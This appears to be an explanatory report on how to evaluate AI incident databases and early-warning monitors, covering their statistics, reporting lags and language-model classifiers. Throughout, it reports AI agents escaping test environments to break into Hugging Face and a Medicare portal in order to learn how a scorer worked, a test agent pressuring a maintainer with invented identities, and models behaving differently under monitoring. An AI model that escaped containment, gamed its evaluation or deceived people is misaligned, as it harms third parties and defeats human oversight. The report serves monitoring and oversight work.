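# Evaluating AI incident monitors and early-warning systems

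## What AI incident monitors do and what evaluating one means

An AI incident monitor is a system that collects and classifies evidence of harm from AI systems in use. Monitors usually record AI incidents, which are events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. Many also record hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Some monitors offer a searchable archive, and others publish trend lines. A few, called early-warning systems, aim to raise an alarm before a defined event. Evaluating a monitor means finding out whether its output is reliable enough for the ways people use it. This includes whether it catches the events it is meant to cover, whether an increase on its charts reflects an increase in harm, and whether any alarms it raises are early and accurate enough to act on.

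### Where the evidence comes from

The best-known monitors rely on news reports. The public submits reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and its editors filter them and attach each accepted report to a numbered incident. By September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1697. The newest entries that month included an Australian broadcaster's story about an AI medical scribe that wrote false drug use into a patient's record, and a California prosecutor's press release about a police officer who tracked a woman, reportedly using a licence-plate reader system.

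The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, does similar work almost entirely by machine. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of September 2025. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day carry an AI-related tag. A small OpenAI model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then repeat this process on the individual articles, and the majority label among an event's articles overrides the event's original label. Another OpenAI model writes the summary and merges duplicates. The document puts the number of incidents or hazards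 found each day at around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports, and it expects them to cover only some of the incidents and hazards that occur.

Other monitors search what users post online. The Loss of Control Observatory, for instance, searches public posts for reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. Posts can reveal events that no newspaper would print, but people post what they find remarkable, and nobody checks their accounts first.

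Developers see much more, because the conversations run on their own servers. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, summarises patterns across many conversations without exposing individual ones. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) repeats the limits that Clio's makers acknowledged: the tool cannot establish what a user intended, its patterns may not carry over to other companies' systems, and chat data do not directly show effects on society. Developers also publish threat reports about misuse that they found and usually stopped, and they choose which cases to include.

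The remaining evidence comes from legally required reports and single-sector registries. US rules on reporting automated-vehicle crashes are an example of both. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, dams and pesticides, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. The dam sector's directory draws on federal programmes, professional bodies, working engineers and private collections. AIID has no comparable support from industry and government. Most of its top contributors come from civil society, and Wei and Heim judge that databases of its kind often lack the information engineers would need to learn from a failure.

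### Recording, estimating trends and warning

These sources can serve three quite different jobs, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

An archive records past incidents, so the natural test is to compare it with an independent record and see what it missed and what it got wrong. Adding an incident late makes an archive only slightly less useful. AIID still improved in September 2026 when it added a Kansas television station's story from October 2022 about a police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife.

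A monitor that catches only one incident in ten can still estimate a trend correctly if it catches one in ten every year, but a change in its coverage or method can distort the trend. AIM switched from older machine-learning techniques to large language models in November 2024, and the OECD has been re-annotating the earlier entries so that the two periods match. Until that work is complete, a jump in recorded incidents around the switch could come from the new classifier.

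The unit of measurement also matters. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's material into 14 themes and classifies each theme's share of the coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. Shares are suited to studying attention but are harder to use for studying harm, because a theme's share can fall while its number of reports rises. A theme that goes from 30 of 100 reports to 45 of 300, for example, has grown by half, but its share has fallen from 30% to 15%.

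A warning has to come before the event it warns of, so evaluating a monitor as a warning system requires a defined future event, a date for each alarm, and a count of false alarms. A good archive may fail this test completely. In October 2024 a man stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. According to the indictment, which a Swiss newspaper reported shortly before his trial, he had used ChatGPT in planning the attack. AIID's entry on the case, which carries a report dated September 2026, may be accurate, but it came nearly two years after the attack.

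### Catches, misses and false flags

Every monitor needs a person or a system to decide which items count, and three measures describe how well that decision is made. In an invented example, a monitor screens 10,000 news events, of which 100 are true AI incidents.

| | True incident | Not an incident | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,840 | 9,860 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

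Sensitivity is the share of true incidents that the monitor flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-incidents that it does not flag (9,840 of 9,900, or 99.4%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are true incidents (80 of 140, or 57%).

More than four in ten of the flagged items are wrong, despite a specificity above 99%, because non-incidents outnumber incidents by 99 to 1 and even a tiny error rate among them produces many false flags. Precision therefore depends on how common the event is. If only 10 of the 10,000 events were true incidents and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would catch 8 of them and still raise about 60 false flags, so precision would drop to about 12%. A precision figure from a year with many incidents does not carry over to a rare and severe kind of harm.

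The table also shows that the check for misses is easy to skip. Anyone can measure precision by reading the 140 flagged items, but the 20 misses are among the 9,860 items the monitor discarded, which outsiders usually never see. Even a reader with access to all the items can't learn from them about incidents that never reached the monitor, such as a harm that no journalist covered.

### What a raw count contains

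Suppose now that the classifier makes no mistakes at all. The number of incidents on the chart is still a product of three things:

reported incidents = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms that someone reports

A monitor's incident count is the product of the amount of use, the harm per use and the share of harms reported, and the count alone does not reveal the separate factors. Suppose use of a chatbot doubles in a year, press interest raises the share of harms reported by half, and the developer's fixes cut the harm per use by a third. The count then doubles (2 × 1.5 × 0.67), although each conversation has become safer. The count would also double if use and reporting stayed flat and the chatbot became twice as dangerous. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page describes an "exponential increase" in incidents and adds in the same sentence that media and academic reports probably capture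 only a small subset. The increase in the data is real, but by itself it does not show which of the three factors grew. Separating them requires an outside estimate of exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held, and some estimate of the share of harms reported.

Reporting can change for reasons unrelated to harm. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Reporting also depends on who receives the reports. The US aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting scheme to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. Wei and Heim regard the result as the gold standard for voluntary schemes. If the regulator took the scheme back, pilots might well file fewer reports even though flying had become no safer.

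### What the law requires

A legal duty to report should make the reporting factor more stable, at least for the events it covers. Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. These mandates differ in what they cover. China's 2023 rules, for example, require companies to report "illegal content", which is not the same as harm.

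Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Since August 2025, they have had to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the unit of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission has since published a reporting template. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

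Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, a class for which the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Article 72 obliges the provider to monitor the system after sale according to a written plan. Article 73 obliges it to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

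- a death or serious harm to health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Providers must generally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, a guide in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, explains that a provider may file an incomplete report first and supplement it later.

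The European Commission had told companies to expect the Article 73 rules in August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the core high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act (hiring and credit scoring among them) and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The Omnibus does not name Articles 72 and 73 among the postponed provisions. But both articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so neither duty will probably have practical effect before the new dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on the Article 72 monitoring plan. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so the mandatory record will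 at first be missing many older systems. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft guidance lists early warning for authorities among the purposes of Article 73. However, the reporting duty begins only after harm has occurred, so a report can only warn of further harm from the same fault.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state and sets up a hotline for the public. New York's RAISE Act, also aimed at frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (Mondaq, April 2026).

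Very little of this material reaches outsiders. SB 53 exempts the incident reports from California's public records law and provides instead for an anonymised, aggregated annual summary. In the EU, the Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on non-compliance and binding commitments, but when the Office receives an incident report, it is only required to pass the relevant information to a national authority.

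The public can still learn of an incident if the company discloses it voluntarily. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the events to the public and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. For now, evaluators will seldom be able to get mandatory reports to check a public monitor against.

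### How mature the methods are

The broadest recent survey of the field is a report by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (The report gives a total of over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) The staff also expanded a literature review from 23 papers to 87, with a cutoff in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted excerpts from the papers and the participants' statements by theme.

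They conclude that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage. Several of their findings apply directly to incident monitors. Each incident database uses its own criteria. The correct labels an evaluator needs to check a monitor's output are often late, expensive or missing. Participants were also unsure what anyone should do once a monitor finds an anomaly.

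The finding is based on expert opinion and a selection of papers, some of which were added at participants' suggestion. NIST did not test any monitor, and its report covers incident monitoring only briefly. The report is good evidence that practitioners in mid-2025 knew of no accepted way to validate these systems. It cannot show how well a given monitor performs, and it leaves out anything published after June 2025.

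Methods from older fields will fill part of the gap, but in AI the monitored system and its developer partly produce both the data and the outcome, which is less true of epidemic or dam surveillance. The developer holds the usage logs and decides which cases to describe publicly. AIM uses OpenAI's models to sort news that includes stories about OpenAI's products. Rao and colleagues also cite cases in which AI systems seem to act differently under monitoring, so a log without incidents may show only that the system behaves well while monitored. A developer that takes a warning seriously may also change the model or close accounts before the harm occurs. An evaluator who compares alarms with later incidents may then count a correct alarm as false. Statisticians call this effect of a prediction on its own outcome performative prediction.

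## Defining the event and dating what was known

Before looking at any results, the evaluator should first write down the event that the monitor should detect (its target), the unit it counts in, what qualifies as an alarm, and how soon after an alarm the event must occur for the alarm to count as correct (the warning window). Leaving these open invites error. Four possible units, three rules for duplicates and three warning windows already make 36 versions of the same test, and a few of them will probably make the monitor look better than it is by chance.

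Some public health researchers register such choices in advance. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University built a system that ranks unusual points in health data so that human reviewers see the most important first. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group registered its code and evaluation plan with OSF, an online registry for study plans, before its experiments began. The main result of the three-month trial, a 54-fold gain in reviewers' speed over the older alert-based method, is easier to trust because the group had committed to its plan beforehand. Registration does not make a measure good, though, and in this case reviewers had designed the metrics themselves.

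### Turning a worry into a testable question

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template for the target and the unit. They call it SORT, for Subject, Opportunity, Risk event and Timeframe, and they modelled it on a template that medical researchers use to frame clinical questions. It produces questions of the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" They applied it to chatbots and self-harm, but it works for other harms too. "Are AI agents getting out of control?", for instance, is too vague to test. One possible SORT version is:

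| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Subject | Organisations other than the agent's developer |
| Opportunity | whose systems an AI agent could reach over the internet while its developer was training, testing or using it internally |
| Risk event | and to which the agent gained access without the organisation's permission |
| Timeframe | per calendar quarter |

Under this wording, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts, but a case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does not, because the agent gained no access. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how an agent in AISI's cyber tests tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Tracking such attempts as well would require a different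 risk event.

Existing monitors differ on this point. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which sets out the OECD's definitions, classifies a near miss as a hazard, while AIID counts "near harm" events as incidents. The refused code could therefore raise the incident count in AIID but only the hazard count in the OECD's database.

A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign of this. In their example, a search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance would return few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or attempted suicides. The evaluator should broaden the question using old data and then keep the wording fixed.

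SORT was designed to compare harm between two periods, so it does not cover the alarm or the warning window. The evaluator of an early-warning system has to add both. The alarm might be "the monitor's weekly score passes a threshold fixed in advance", and the window might be "at least one such break-in occurs within the next 90 days".

### Units of count and duplicates

The OECD defines an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm. Perset and Aranda explain that the wording allows for small incidents that together amount to a serious one. That is sensible for a legal definition, but it doesn't settle whether to count such a series as one incident or several.

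A case from the summer of 2026 shows how much the count depends on the unit. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. According to IST, the review found three incidents across six runs, and in one of them a software package ran on 15 systems whose owners had nothing to do with the test. An evaluator could correctly record this as one disclosure, three incidents, six runs or at least 15 affected systems.

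AIID's editors describe the same difficulty in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). When they reviewed the database, it held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. A chart of reports can therefore rise simply because each incident attracts more coverage.

To count incidents instead, the editors have to make hard decisions. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use or when the harm ended, and the case could be counted as one incident or as one for each family. Entries also differ greatly in size. One AIID entry covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, while another covers a single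 pile-up in a tunnel.

The editors proposed classifying repeated failures as "variants", meaning incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as an incident already in the database. This keeps the archive readable, but if a translation tool makes the same offensive error a thousand times and the database files 999 of those cases as variants, the incident count rises by one. Such a count measures how many kinds of failure have come to light and is a poor measure of how much harm they did.

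Automated monitors tend to err in the other direction, recording one event as several incidents when press coverage continues. The OECD's AIM groups articles within a rolling four-day window, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that it may treat articles published further apart as separate events. News about the Hugging Face attack came out on 16 July, 21 July, 5 August and 26 August, so AIM could easily have recorded the attack several times.

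The effect on a trend can be large. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for entries that matched their self-harm question:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| AIM: individual cases, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID: individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
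| AIID: estimated instances of harm | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 times |

Two AIID entries account for nearly all of the increase in the last row. One covers an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covers an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. Neither describes a single event. In AIM, most of the tenfold growth disappears once duplicates and composite stories are removed.

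Individual cases tripled in both databases, but the two are not independent evidence if, as is probable, they draw on many of the same news stories. The counts are also so small that one more AIM case in 2024 would have cut the growth there from threefold to 1.5-fold. The data support a rise in reported cases, but there are too few cases to estimate its size.

### The dates of an incident

Even a well-defined incident has several dates. It occurs, someone detects it, someone attributes it to an AI system, someone notifies the affected organisation or the authorities, the public learns of it, and it enters a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar sequence as a funnel, with incidents dropping out at every stage. Those that get through are delayed, and the stages do not always occur in the same order.

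Two cases from 2026 have unusually complete chronologies. In both, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into another organisation's systems. The second involved a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 8–13 July, with the peak on 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Detection | By 16 July at Hugging Face; first alert at OpenAI on 19 July | By 12 August at OpenAI |
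| Attribution to OpenAI's agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Notification of the affected organisation | Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | 10 September |
| Publication | 16 July; OpenAI named as the source on 21 July | More than three months after the breach |

The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's internal alert come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared three days after the peak ended. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, but Hugging Face could not identify the model. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly (OpenAI, 2026). A monitor that sorts incidents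 by developer therefore could not have listed this one under OpenAI until five days after the disclosure.

In the Medicare case the delays were far longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs them from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September, at 2.42 a.m. Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff noticed the message about 35 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after the email.

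Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June in US time to 10 September in Australian time. In either country's time, the gap is 83 days. A one-day error hardly matters here, but it would matter for a monitor said to detect incidents a day or two before the news reports them.

Of the 83 days, at most 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 passed between the record and the email. A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident, like the 15 days in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, could have shortened only the second period. OpenAI would have had to review its logs sooner to shorten the first.

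The choice of date can also make a late alarm look early. Suppose a monitor had warned on 1 July that AI agents might break into government systems. The alarm would have come 71 days before OpenAI's email but 12 days after the breach. If the purpose is to prevent harm, the evaluator has to use the date of occurrence. The date of publication is a fair standard only for a monitor whose stated purpose is to inform people sooner than the news does.

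### What the data looked like at the time

To judge an alarm fairly, an evaluator needs to know what information the monitor had at the time of the alarm. As-of data are the data as they stood on a past date, before later additions and corrections.

The public account of the Hugging Face attack changed repeatedly. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported a breach by an AI agent, before OpenAI had come forward. As of 24 July, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Dubach's personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected its statement of how long the campaign lasted and, on 30 July, its account of which outside parties were involved.

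The reported motive also changed. OpenAI first wrote that its models had broken in to obtain the solutions to a test. In August METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that had studied the agents' transcripts, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. An archive that stores only the latest account of this incident therefore contains a date, a developer and a motive that were not available to outside monitors in mid-July.

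Evaluators can avoid this problem if someone saved earlier versions of the database. AIID offers its data as downloadable snapshots, so an outsider who keeps them can see what it contained on a given day. AIM's past contents are harder to reconstruct because it allows no bulk download and exports at most 100 results at a time, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

Late additions to an earlier period are called backfill. On 1 July 2026, a chart of the outside organisations that AI agents broke into between April and June would have lacked the Medicare breach and the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents, which dates from April. Both belong on the chart now, and later reviews of old logs may add more.

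Backfill makes the most recent months look better than they were. In an invented example, 60 reportable incidents occur every month. Half are known by the end of that month, 80% one month later, 95% two months later and all of them three months later.

| Month of occurrence | Known on 1 May | Known on 1 June | Known on 1 July | Known on 1 August |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April | 30 | 48 | 57 | 60 |
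| May | – | 30 | 48 | 57 |
| June | – | – | 30 | 48 |

Each column shows the data as it stood on one date, and each row shows how the count for one month rose over time. Someone who opened the monitor on 1 July would see 57, 48 and 30 incidents and might conclude that the problem had roughly halved, although it had not changed.

### Estimating the reports still to come

Nowcasting means estimating the present level of something from incomplete reports. The simplest version uses one division:

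estimated incidents = reports so far ÷ share normally reported by this point

If half of all incidents are usually reported within a month, 30 reports for last month imply about 60 incidents. The same method corrects the other two figures in the 1 July column, since 48 ÷ 0.8 and 57 ÷ 0.95 are both 60. Even if the 50% is exactly right, the estimate is uncertain, because chance alone could produce 30 reports from anywhere between about 45 and 75 incidents.

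The correction fails when reporting speeds up or slows down. Suppose a new law raises the share of incidents reported within a month from 50% to 75%, while the true number of incidents stays at 60. The monitor now receives 45 reports, divides by the old 50% and estimates 90 incidents, a false increase of 50%.

A change in the mix of incidents has a similar effect. Reports of deepfakes tend to arrive within days, and reports about autonomous vehicles after months. If deepfakes double and vehicle incidents do not, a single correction for both will exaggerate the rise, because it allows for late deepfake reports that will not arrive. Separate corrections for each type avoid this, but each is based on fewer incidents.

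The method doesn't help with rare and severe incidents, because a month without reports is normal for them and zero reports divided by any share is still zero. It also can't account for incidents that no one ever reports.

The assumption of a steady delay is especially doubtful for harms that developers discover in their own logs. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's three incidents came to light because the companies searched past runs, and such searches turn up old cases in batches. Publication policy also distorts estimates of the delay. In September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", and the six reports came from faster tracks. A delay estimated from those six would be too short for cases with outside victims, which are often the ones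 a warning system most needs to count.

### Testing a monitor on the past

A backtest runs a monitor on historical data as if it were operating live. If the evaluator uses data that was corrected later, the monitor gets information it would not have had at the time.

Suppose that in the invented example the true number of incidents rises from 60 in May to 84 in June, and the monitor raises an alarm when one month exceeds the previous one by 25%. The rise in the final data is 40%, so a careless backtest would date the alarm to 1 July. But the live data on that day would have shown a decline, with 48 incidents for May and 42 for June. By 1 August the counts would have been 57 and 67, a rise still below the threshold. The alarm would have come on 1 September, two months later than in the backtest.

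Corrections can also hide false alarms. Joshi and colleagues give a public health example in which data quality problems produced large spikes in reported cases while actual cases were falling, and several forecasts then spiked too. If someone later removes the faulty spikes from the record, a backtest on the corrected data will make those forecasts look better than they were in use.

Many monitors also learn from past examples, and the evaluator has to split those examples into training and test data by time. A random split can put articles about the same incident on both sides. A model trained on an August article about the Hugging Face attack would easily "detect" the attack in a July article. The split should be based on when information became available. The Medicare breach occurred in June, but a monitor relying on public sources could not have learned from it before the government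 announced it, so it does not belong in a training set that ends on 1 July.

In monitors built on language models, information about later events can also leak in through the model's training data, and splitting the evaluation data cannot prevent this. Suppose a model's training data extend to August 2026, and an evaluator shows it only documents from before 8 July and asks how likely an AI agent is to break into another company within a month. Its estimate may still reflect training text about what happened next. Telling the model to ignore later events is no safeguard, because the evaluator cannot check whether it has done so.

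A model that searches the web can find the outcome even if its training ended before the outcome was known. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face is dated 21 July, but the page includes updates from 28 and 29 July, so a search limited to pages dated 21 July or earlier could return those updates. Copies of each page saved on the relevant day are safer than a date filter.

Labels can also leak later information into a backtest. The OECD's re-annotation of older AIM entries helps trend research, but the new labels are risky to use in a backtest. A model that classifies a 2023 story as an "incident" or "hazard" today may draw on information about what happened afterwards, which no monitor could have had in 2023.

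To check whether a model is remembering outcomes rather than predicting them, evaluators can compare its accuracy on events before and after the end of its training data. A sharp drop suggests that it was remembering, although the later events may also have been harder to predict. A cleaner solution is to use a model whose training ended before the test period begins. That model will usually be older and weaker, so the result may be a poor guide to how well the system the operator would use now performs.

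A forward test avoids the leak. The operator records each alarm with its date and waits to see what happens. This may take only a few months for common incidents, but it could take years for rare and severe ones, and by then the operator will probably have replaced the model.

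## Checking the classifiers that produce the counts

Several of the best-known monitors now use a language model to decide what counts as an incident. The model compares a news story or post with a definition and returns a label or score. Even the AI Incident Database, which relies on human editors, has built a language-model tool to classify its reports, because they could arrive faster than people can analyse them.

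Before reading a trend from a classifier's output, an evaluator needs to know how often the classifier is wrong. A steady error rate may not affect the direction of the trend, but the rate can change when the operator switches models or when people begin to write about different things. To measure the error rate, the evaluator has people label a random sample of items without seeing the classifier's answers, then compares their labels with the classifier's. The sample has to include items that the classifier rejected.

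### AIM's news pipeline

The OECD describes five steps between a news article and an entry in AIM, and each can introduce its own kind of error.

| Step | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Event Registry supplies events with an AI-related tag, such as "generative AI" or "facial recognition" | An incident without a tag never enters |
| Event filter | GPT-4o mini reads a summary of each event and discards those that look unrelated; GPT-4o labels the rest | The summary may leave out the AI system's role |
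| Article check | The same models read the articles themselves, and the event takes the most common label | Copies of one agency report repeat the same error |
| Description | o3-mini writes the title, summary, harm type and severity from three articles by highly ranked outlets | The entry may describe the harm wrongly |
| Merging | Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them | One event becomes two entries, or two events become one |

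Losses accumulate because no later step can restore an incident that an earlier one removed. If retrieval, the event filter and the article check each kept 95% of true incidents, only about 86% would get through all three. The vote among articles should reduce errors. With three articles and an independent 10% chance of error on each, the majority would be wrong about 3% of the time. The actual reduction is probably smaller because the errors aren't independent, since newspapers reprint the same agency copy and the same model reads every version.

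The OECD names the models and publishes its definitions, but it gives no sensitivity, specificity or precision for any step. The number of events kept doesn't show how accurate the classifiers are. AIM keeps only 10 to 30 of about 1,000 events a day, and a classifier with 99% specificity would wrongly keep about 10 on a day with no true incidents.

Outsiders can at least inspect what AIM accepts, because each entry includes a short, model-written explanation of its label. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for example, is an entry based on a news story about the Loss of Control Observatory's figures for July. The story reported more than 300 incidents, but AIM filed it as one incident. The explanation also rules out "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", two categories that do not appear in the published method. The live system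 therefore seems to use different instructions from the documented ones, so an evaluator who rebuilt the documented pipeline might be testing a different system. Another AIM entry combines a break-in at a simulated company network, part of a UK test, with real breaches of Canadian government services.

These examples show that errors occur but not how often. The OECD's site lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Two people could estimate AIM's precision to within about five percentage points by labelling a random sample of 400. Estimating its sensitivity would require access to the events that AIM discards each day.

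### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory has published far more about its classifier. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Observatory, and AISI funded the prototype. The Observatory searches X for evidence of "scheming", which *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as open disobedience or concealment on its own. Many of its incidents would therefore not meet the OECD's definition, which requires harm.

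The process has four stages:

1. A keyword search collects posts that mention AI together with a term for scheming or an expression of alarm. Each post must also contain an image or a link to a shared chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 the search found 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model screens out posts that are clearly irrelevant. Its instructions tell it to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts remained.
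3. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the text and images and gives each post a score from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means that the evidence is clear and a mundane explanation is less plausible than a scheming-related one, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the report not fully credible. Of the remaining posts, 895 scored 5 or more.
4. The researchers remove duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

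The 183,420 posts that the abstract calls "transcripts" are only those that passed the loose first screen. Fewer than one in 200 of them reached the cut-off.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold.

#### How well the scores agree with people

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two experts scored each post, and nine language models then scored the posts three times each. The researchers compared the scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement on an ordered scale. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

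The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus, which was usually the average of their scores. The researchers' comparison of these figures somewhat favours the model, because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than either person's. A third expert as reliable as the first two would be expected to reach about 0.76 against the consensus. The researchers also picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts that they used to report its performance. The result suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 scores these posts about as well as another expert would, which is respectable for such a difficult judgement.

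But the test was not designed to measure the error rates that matter most for a count. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour and posts with none, so they are not a random sample, and the paper reports neither precision nor sensitivity. A classifier that wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 200 would have produced about 900 false flags from the 183,420 posts, roughly the 895 that the Observatory found. To keep false flags below a tenth of that total, it could wrongly accept only about one in 2,000. Even a perfect result on 52 posts could not rule out an error rate of one in 20.

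False flags would be easy to check for, because two reviewers could estimate precision to within about five percentage points by labelling a random sample of 300 of the 895 flagged posts. Missed cases are harder to check for, because they lie among the 3.2 million posts that the first screen discarded and the more than 182,000 that scored below 5. If one discarded post in 10,000 described a true incident, the first screen alone would have missed about 320, yet a random sample of 1,000 discarded posts would probably contain none.

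Small shifts in scoring can also change the count a lot. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A scorer who was one point stricter throughout would have found only 182 incidents. The researchers describe scores of 7 to 9 in their prompt as the ones that should reliably indicate trends when added up over time, but only 30 incidents in five months scored that high.

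#### Whether errors could explain the rise

A constant error rate can't explain the 4.9-fold increase. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month had been false positives, the same error rate would have produced only about 112 in the last month, when 1.7 times as many posts were screened. A constant error rate would make the growth look smaller than it was. If 30 of the first 65 incidents were false positives, about 51 of the final 319 would be too, and true incidents would have risen from 35 to 268, more than sevenfold.

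It is less clear that the error rate was constant. Several new coding agents came out during these months, and posts about them often show an agent doing something its user did not ask for. The classifier has to distinguish agents that were pursuing a different goal from agents that had misunderstood. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data. If the classifier errs more often on these posts than on complaints about chatbots, its false flags will have grown with the popularity of coding agents. Reviewers could test this by labelling all 65 incidents from the first month and 100 from the last, without seeing the dates.

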